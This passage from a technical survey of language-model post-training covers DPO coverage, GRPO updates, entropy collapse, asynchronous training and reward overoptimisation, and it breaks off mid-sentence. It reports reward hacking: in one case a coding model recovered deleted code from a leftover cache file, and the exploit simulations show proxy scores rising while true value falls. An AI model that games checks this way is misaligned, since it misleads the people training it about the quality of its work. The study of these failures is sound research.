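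This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose that in the multiplication example, training lowers the probability of 102 from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of 62 from 0.6 to 0.1. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 because the probability of 62 fell by a larger factor, and the model now ranks the pair correctly. But it gives the right answer only half as often as before, and the remaining 0.7 of the probability has gone to answers that aren't in the dataset. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the preferred answers in the stored pairs became less probable during training, most of all in the offline runs. With online training, an answer that gains this much probability soon appears in a batch and receives a score.

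### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this weakness precise. They assume that the stored answers come from the starting policy and ask how well those answers cover a new policy π. Their measure is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same answer:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

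If an answer had a probability of 0.001 at the start and has a probability of 0.5 now, C is at least 500. The new policy gives it half the time, although the answer hardly appears in the data.

Their counterexample has three possible answers. The starting policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and people like the first two equally. The DPO loss depends only on how likely these two answers are relative to each other, so it is the same for the starting policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) as for (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The second policy gives the third answer 90% of the time, although nobody has judged it, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when the reward it implicitly learns is almost exactly right for the answers in the data.

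Online RLHF is safer because it estimates the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. If the starting model gave the third answer a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the KL divergence would be about 12, and nine out of ten sampled answers would reveal the problem.

Both methods have a guarantee if coverage is good enough. When the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the data, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of order C√ε, where C is the coverage constant. For DPO, C has to hold for all policies. For online RLHF, it has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. Offline training can therefore suffice when the starting policy gives every possible answer a reasonable probability, as it might on a multiple-choice test. For free text, C is far too large to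 be useful if it has to cover literally all policies. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of ten word pieces, so at least one has a starting probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, and for a policy that always gives that answer, C is at least about 10⁴⁷. Even the constant for online RLHF can be exponentially large, so the theorem is more useful for showing that the methods differ than for predicting by how much.

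The team then built HyPO, which adds to DPO only the part of online training identified in the theorem. HyPO trains on the stored pairs but samples fresh answers to estimate the KL penalty, without scoring their quality. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to write summaries, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO still did worse than PPO, a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm, so poor coverage probably accounts for only part of the gap.

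The shuffling experiment doesn't rule out this explanation. Shuffled online data cover the answers the online policy gave, but an offline policy trained on them can still drift towards other answers.

### Checking can be easier than writing

Three of the same researchers, including DAgger's co-author Bagnell, later looked for a different cause in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper first proves that online and offline training should give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the best fit. Sampling new answers creates no new information about what people want. DAgger's advantage is also hard to carry over to language models, because they can only add text and have no obvious way to undo a mistake.

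The gap still appeared in their experiments. They trained models to summarise posts, using DPO both online and offline with the same starting checkpoint, preference data and settings. In the online version, each new pair came from 25 summaries written by the policy. Online training achieved a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the reward model was trained on all the preference data or a small fraction of it.

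Swamy and colleagues don't think coverage can explain all of this, partly because both versions used the same regularisation towards an earlier policy. That argument isn't decisive, since the same formula can affect different answers differently. They also point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO leaves some of the gap, as the HyPO results suggest.

Their own explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. In a maze, a checker only needs to test whether a path reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every point. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, a reward model can learn more from the same preference data than a policy can. Online training then only has to search among policies that score well under a simple rule.

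Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, which suggests that checking is simple. If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when checking is as hard as writing, and the team tested this in two ways.

In one test the summaries were only two words long, and online training added at most about one percentage point. The other test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on how many words appear in the same order as in a human-written summary. Computing this score requires the human summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it. Online training did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline training improved it slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

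Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, which makes good coverage easier. A reward model that can't see the human summary will also predict ROUGE-L poorly, and bad scores would undermine online training regardless of why it usually does better. The two explanations are compatible. Coverage limits which outputs the policy can shift toward undetected, and the generation–verification gap affects how accurately those outputs are scored.

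The puzzle arises only when the evaluator learned from the stored data. A program that checks a new answer to a maths problem adds information that the stored pairs did not contain.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training a model on a new task can damage its older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Across dozens of runs with different settings, when the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty.

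Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, which a model gives with probability 0.3 and 0.1, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. If it learns only from its own right answers, it moves towards giving A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from its starting distribution. If it learns from a supplied dataset in which the answer is always B, it moves towards giving B every time, at a divergence of 2.30. Both methods lead to a model that is always right, but the model trained on the dataset changes much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the model's own right answers gives the always-right distribution closest to the starting one. Under further conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-right policy that the model can represent.

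Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning because it learns from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of on-policy training, the team used the chemistry questions to compare two on-policy methods and two offline ones, with one of each pair learning from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods behaved alike and caused less forgetting than the offline ones.

The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the team could also calculate which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so training on the model's own outputs is a convenient way to keep the change small, but not the only one.

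However, measuring divergence on the new task has limits. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), the loss of performance on an old task is bounded by the divergence on that task's data, so a KL penalty on new prompts protects old skills only if the old and new data are similar enough. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained on school maths lost more safety and helpfulness the further they moved from their starting point, but larger models lost less.

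On-policy distillation is the closest relative of DAgger among these methods. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next word piece at every point in that answer. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that had safety instructions in its prompt. On medical questions, which were not part of this training, the student scored about four points higher than one trained off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that acts as its own teacher. When trained on-policy on programming problems, the model balanced learning and forgetting better than it did with GRPO. It learned less and forgot more when it was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers instead.

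*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) made a more controlled comparison and found no such benefit. It distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, independently varying whether the student or the teacher generated the answers, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate. The best average accuracy was 72% with the students' answers and 73% with the teachers'. At the lower learning rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the answers made much less difference.

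Training on the students' own answers did help on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, though the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. It also mattered more with reverse KL, a loss that gives most weight to the word pieces the student favours, than with forward KL, which gives most weight to those the teacher favours.

A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the earlier results, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from many settings. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot less but no longer reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. The student models that Piskorz and colleagues trained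 with forward KL forgot less and still learned the new task as well. They were trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the one chosen word piece. With this richer signal, it may matter less who writes the answers.

### How fresh the outputs need to be

Generating new answers takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to do it in large batches between updates. Lanchantin and colleagues tried different refresh intervals with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their results show how large these batches can be. They call the schedules between offline and fully online training "semi-online" DPO. One of their tests, Math500, is a set of maths problems. In the other two, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

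| Training | Math500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | Not tried | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
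| GRPO, refresh every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In maths, the standard errors are more than one point, so there is no clear difference between refreshing at every update and every hundredth. Even refreshing every hundred updates beat offline DPO by about five points. The schedule mattered more for open-ended requests. Refreshing every ten updates lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points, although it made little difference on AlpacaEval, and refreshing every hundred was unstable.

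The amount of data may be part of the reason. The open-ended training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the model got through in 32 updates. In 100 updates it would have seen each prompt about three times, always with answers from the same earlier copy of the model. The maths set had more than 250,000 problems.

Other experiments also suggest that some delay is acceptable. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data slightly did not change performance, which fell only once the order was well mixed. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data could reduce it substantially. These results concern fresh answers, while Meta has tested fresh prompts on its chat characters.

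The evidence therefore supports training on answers from a recent version of the model, which need not be the current one. A version a hundred updates old was recent enough for the maths problems, while for open-ended requests five updates was safer than ten. The number of updates is only a rough guide, because ten updates at a high learning rate can change the model more than a hundred at a low one. The KL divergence between the model in training and the copy that writes its answers would measure this change more directly, but these experiments refreshed the copy on a fixed schedule. Longer delays also make the updates less reliable.

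## How repeated updates change the model and its own training data

Each update in online training changes both the answers in the next batch and the questions the model can still learn from. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is simple enough that both effects can be worked out by hand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO. It uses the average score of a group of answers in place of the second network that PPO trains to predict how well the policy will do.

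### One GRPO update with eight answers

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, often eight.
2. An evaluator scores them, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. This gives the answer's advantage.
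5. It makes the word pieces in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable, up to a limit.

For an answer with score r_i, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If seven are right, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

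Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how much the whole group moves the model in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For right-or-wrong scores, the size of the update is proportional to their standard deviation, so an even split between right and wrong produces the largest update. The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division in step 4, which makes the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

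| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Relative update, GRPO | Relative update, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

When only one answer in the group is right, the GRPO update is 66% as large as when half are right, or 44% without the division. Lambert notes that removing the division therefore gives less weight to questions the model rarely solves, which may be valuable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation used a separate adjustable probability for each of 6,000 questions instead of a language model, so learning on one question could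 not help with another.

The limit in step 5 matters because developers often make several updates from one batch. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, made eight in some of their experiments. From the second update on, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. The importance ratio measures the difference for each word piece:

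$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{piece} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{piece} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

GRPO then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, a word piece in a right answer stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was under the old policy. A word piece in a wrong answer stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. Updates for other pieces can still push the probability past these limits. The limits allow smaller absolute changes for rare pieces. A piece with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping starts, but a piece with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

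### Questions that are too easy or too hard

If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers all get the same score is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is less than 1% for a question the model solves half the time, about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time, and about 85% for one it solves 2% of the time.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common such questions are using 215,608 maths problems from the Big-Math dataset, which records how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem in 64 attempts. With eight answers per question, 44% of the groups would give no signal, and with 64 answers, 17% still would. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in every attempt and 4.0% in none, and no realistic group size would help much with those.

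As the model improves, more of the questions become easy for it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems. The share of problems the model got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at around 72%.

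The simplest response is to replace groups that give no signal, as the DAPO algorithm does by sampling other questions until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest but generated 3.5 times as many answers. Replacement also stops working well if the pool contains few questions of the right difficulty.

Developers can add harder tasks as a model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company's coding model began to solve most of its training problems, so the team selected and created harder ones throughout the run. The team used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. New tasks can have new loopholes. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache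 file.

Chat replies usually can't be counted as right or wrong. At Meta, Nie and colleagues first considered choosing the prompts with the lowest average reward. But their reward model gave long conversations lower scores regardless of reply quality, so this rule picked role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. They instead favoured prompts where the scores of several replies varied widely, which is close to what GRPO needs. They also trained the same checkpoint on prompts from the latest model's conversations and, separately, on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on users, the newer prompts increased depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with the older ones. A useful set of prompts for a deployed model can therefore go out of date even when the policy writes new replies to them.

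### How answers become less varied

Training on questions the model gets right can still change how it answers. In the earlier example, a question has two right answers, A and B, which the model gives with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The evaluator scores them equally, but B is missing from 43% of groups of eight answers, compared with 6% for A, so the updates reinforce A more often.

The effect builds up over repeated updates. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the first update raises A's number three times as much as B's on average. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, A's probability is about 0.80 and B's is still about 0.10. The ratio between them has grown from 3:1 to 8:1, even though the evaluator does not favour A.

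Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is zero when the model always makes the same choice:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the example, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.64 if all wrong answers are counted as one outcome. Cui and colleagues measured entropy in real models by averaging it over the choices of each next word piece. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code, and did nothing to preserve entropy. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance.

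The relation between validation performance R and entropy fitted a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Performance rises by about 1.07a as entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but by only 0.65a as entropy falls from 0.5 to zero, where performance reaches b − a. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. They caution that the law may not be universal, since experiments with other models or with off-policy data have shown different patterns.

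Their analysis also explains why entropy rises or falls. It falls when choices that are already probable tend to have higher advantages, and it rises when a rare choice has a high advantage. In their measurements, the first effect dominated throughout training, most of all on easy questions. A model that has lost entropy may also judge its own answers less well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger losses of entropy went with a poorer match between confidence and accuracy.

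### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A model with less varied answers can score higher when it gets one attempt per question but lower when it gets many. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a test has two questions, which the starting model solves 50% and 1% of the time. The model's average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 51%.

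Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained on automatically checked answers did better than their starting models at small k, but worse at large k. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team checked the reasoning behind the starting model's right answers to the hardest school maths questions it could solve, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions. They concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas learning from a stronger teacher can add them.

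Chen, Zheng and colleagues object that the total hides gains as well as losses. They tracked the problems that their starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these during training, mostly early on, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. On two hard tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

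They also tried training only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from these questions because it subtracts the group's mean score, so the team gave each wrong answer a score of −1 without subtracting the mean. The updates then moved probability away from the sampled mistakes. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests, while training only on questions with more successes tended to lower it.

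Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 tries on average, there is a 77% chance that it will fail 256 times in a row. The question can therefore look impossible before training and solvable afterwards, even if the model could already solve it occasionally. For a user who asks only once, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 50% is still a new ability in practice.

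Later work partly supports both sides. *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed the training of a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher helped the model with problems near or beyond the limit of its ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidated what the model had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

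These experiments suggest that most updates in a long run make the model more reliable on questions it could already solve, and that gains on previously unsolved questions come mainly from early training, harder tasks or outside help. Performance does decline at large k, but the decline depends on which questions the developers keep training on.

### Keeping more variety

Keeping entropy stable is not enough to improve performance. When Cui and colleagues rewarded entropy directly, a small bonus had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept it stable, but performance fell.

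A technique called Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare word pieces in good answers increase more. Cui and colleagues instead targeted the word pieces that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these out of the update, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to their probabilities. The two methods act on between 0.02% and 0.2% of word pieces. The table shows average scores on seven maths tests.

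| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues changed which questions the model trains on. Their method uses the number of right answers in a group to estimate how much further improvement could raise pass@k, and skips questions with little left to gain. On a set of 2025 competition problems, the starting model scored 7.4% on pass@1 and 53.3% on pass@256. Training with GRPO changed these scores to 10.8% and 46.7%, and training with the new method changed them to 9.9% and 63.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems, but the method also matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on the three other tests.

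Stopping earlier is simpler. With a training method that gives more weight to wrong answers than to right ones, training for five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one test from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 by about three points. That trade can be worthwhile for a programmer with a reliable test suite, who can generate many answers and keep one that passes. It is less suitable for someone who asks a chatbot for a fact, because they usually see only one answer.

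### Learning from an older policy's answers

The methods above assume that the answers come from the current policy or a very recent one. However, answers vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the longest before each update leaves expensive hardware idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some machines generate answers while others update the model, but the answers are stale by the time the model learns from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay that builds up while the model is still writing an answer from the delay while finished answers wait to be used in training.

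The importance ratio can correct for this in principle. Suppose the old policy gives the right answer, 102, with probability 0.4, and the current one gives it with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Weighting each 102 by 1.25 makes the average score of the old policy's answers 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, which is the current policy's success rate.

For long answers the correction becomes very noisy, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its word pieces. If each of 1,000 pieces has become 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000, and one answer can dominate the batch. GRPO avoids this by treating each piece separately, but doesn't fully correct for the change in the text that came before. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that clipping the ratio of each whole answer leaves a bias even with very large groups.

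In an early study, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that online DPO tolerated stale answers better than the other methods they tried, and that larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones. Training asynchronously, they produced an 8-billion-parameter chatbot in half the time of a synchronous run, with the same final performance.

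*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much delay is safe by varying the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the answers. The experiments used plain GRPO on maths problems with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and both sizes gave the same results. The table shows how many updates ran before the reward collapsed.

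| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Doubling the interval between refreshes roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate only postponed the failure, and reward often improved first, so early improvement is weak evidence that a setting is safe. At 32 updates between refreshes, a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, while 10⁻⁷ failed after 320. The exact times in the table are uncertain because the team could only date a collapse to a refresh, and most settings had a single run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long at each learning rate that failed.

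Better algorithms can tolerate more delay. *GAC* (2026) tested its method, gradient alignment control, on seven reasoning benchmarks at a delay setting of 16. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training, while other methods for stale data scored four to five points lower. At a setting of 32, plain GRPO collapsed, but gradient alignment control remained stable.

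A mismatch can also arise without any delay. Large systems often generate answers with software built for speed and update the model with different software. Because of rounding and differences in the order of calculations, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word piece, even with identical weights. The usual GRPO ratio misses this if the training software calculates both of its probabilities: it equals 1 at the first update, whatever the generating software did. Nie and colleagues therefore multiply Meta's GRPO objective by a second ratio,

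$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_gen is the policy that actually produced the answer. If the training software gives a word piece a probability of 0.50 and the generating software gave it 0.48, this ratio is 1.04. Such differences also multiply over a long answer, so a mismatch too small to notice in one word piece can still distort an update.

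## Optimising against an evaluator that does not change

Stale answers can make a training run fail, but so can an evaluator that overrates some bad answers, even when the answers are fresh. Most runs keep the same evaluator throughout.

### More rounds act like a weaker KL penalty

A simple model of training is Hedge with scores in place of losses, so an output y with a high score r(y) gains probability:

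$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z_k}$$

Here η is again the step size, and Z_k makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out, this is also the update of natural policy gradient, an idealised relative of the algorithms that developers use on language models. Because the scores never change, the factors from successive rounds simply multiply. After k rounds from a starting policy p₀,

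$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad \lambda = k\eta$$

A KL penalty leads to the same formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Call that policy π*. A short proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the training objective, which in the notation used here becomes

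$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Comparing the two formulas gives λ = 1/β. Training for k rounds with no penalty therefore ends at the same policy as training to convergence with β = 1/(kη), so doubling the number of rounds has the same effect as halving β.

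Suppose a model starts with three kinds of answer. Good answers make up 60%, with a proxy score and true value of 1. Poor answers make up 39.9% and score 0 on both. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, such as confident answers in a format that the evaluator overrates, and have a proxy score of 3 but a true value of 0.

| λ | True value (share of good answers) | Share of poor answers | Share of exploits | Average proxy score | KL divergence from the start |
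|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.019 | 0.394 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 2.66 | 5.36 |

At first the exploit is too rare to matter, and good answers replace poor ones. But each unit increase in λ multiplies the ratio of exploits to good answers by e² ≈ 7.4. Under this update, an output gains probability only while its score is above the current average. Good answers score 1, so they start to lose probability when the average proxy score passes 1. That happens at λ ≈ 1.77, where the true value peaks at 0.854. The proxy score keeps rising after this point, so a developer who sees only the proxy can't tell that the true value has started to fall.

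If λ keeps growing, the policy eventually produces only its top-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect evaluator. The model would then just repeat the single best answer.

Real training follows this formula only roughly because it learns from samples. At the start, 99% of groups of eight answers would not contain the exploit. This delays the problem but does not prevent it, since a batch of 8,000 answers would contain about eight exploits.

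The path that training takes also affects the final policy. Some developers periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. According to the formula, k rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) confirm this equivalence mathematically in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they found that no single penalty matched the resets in practice. A 1-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries had a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. They think the resets helped because each round continued after the reward had levelled off, which moved the policy towards answers that the reward model scored more accurately.

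### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of this rise and fall. The OpenAI researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reference. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

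They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged: it generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted a different curve for each method:

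| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero | At 4 times the peak's KL divergence | At 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and falls to zero at a KL divergence of 25. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at n = 60,000.

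Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

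Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real. The true score still keeps rising, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall. They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

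The reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still declined.

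How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

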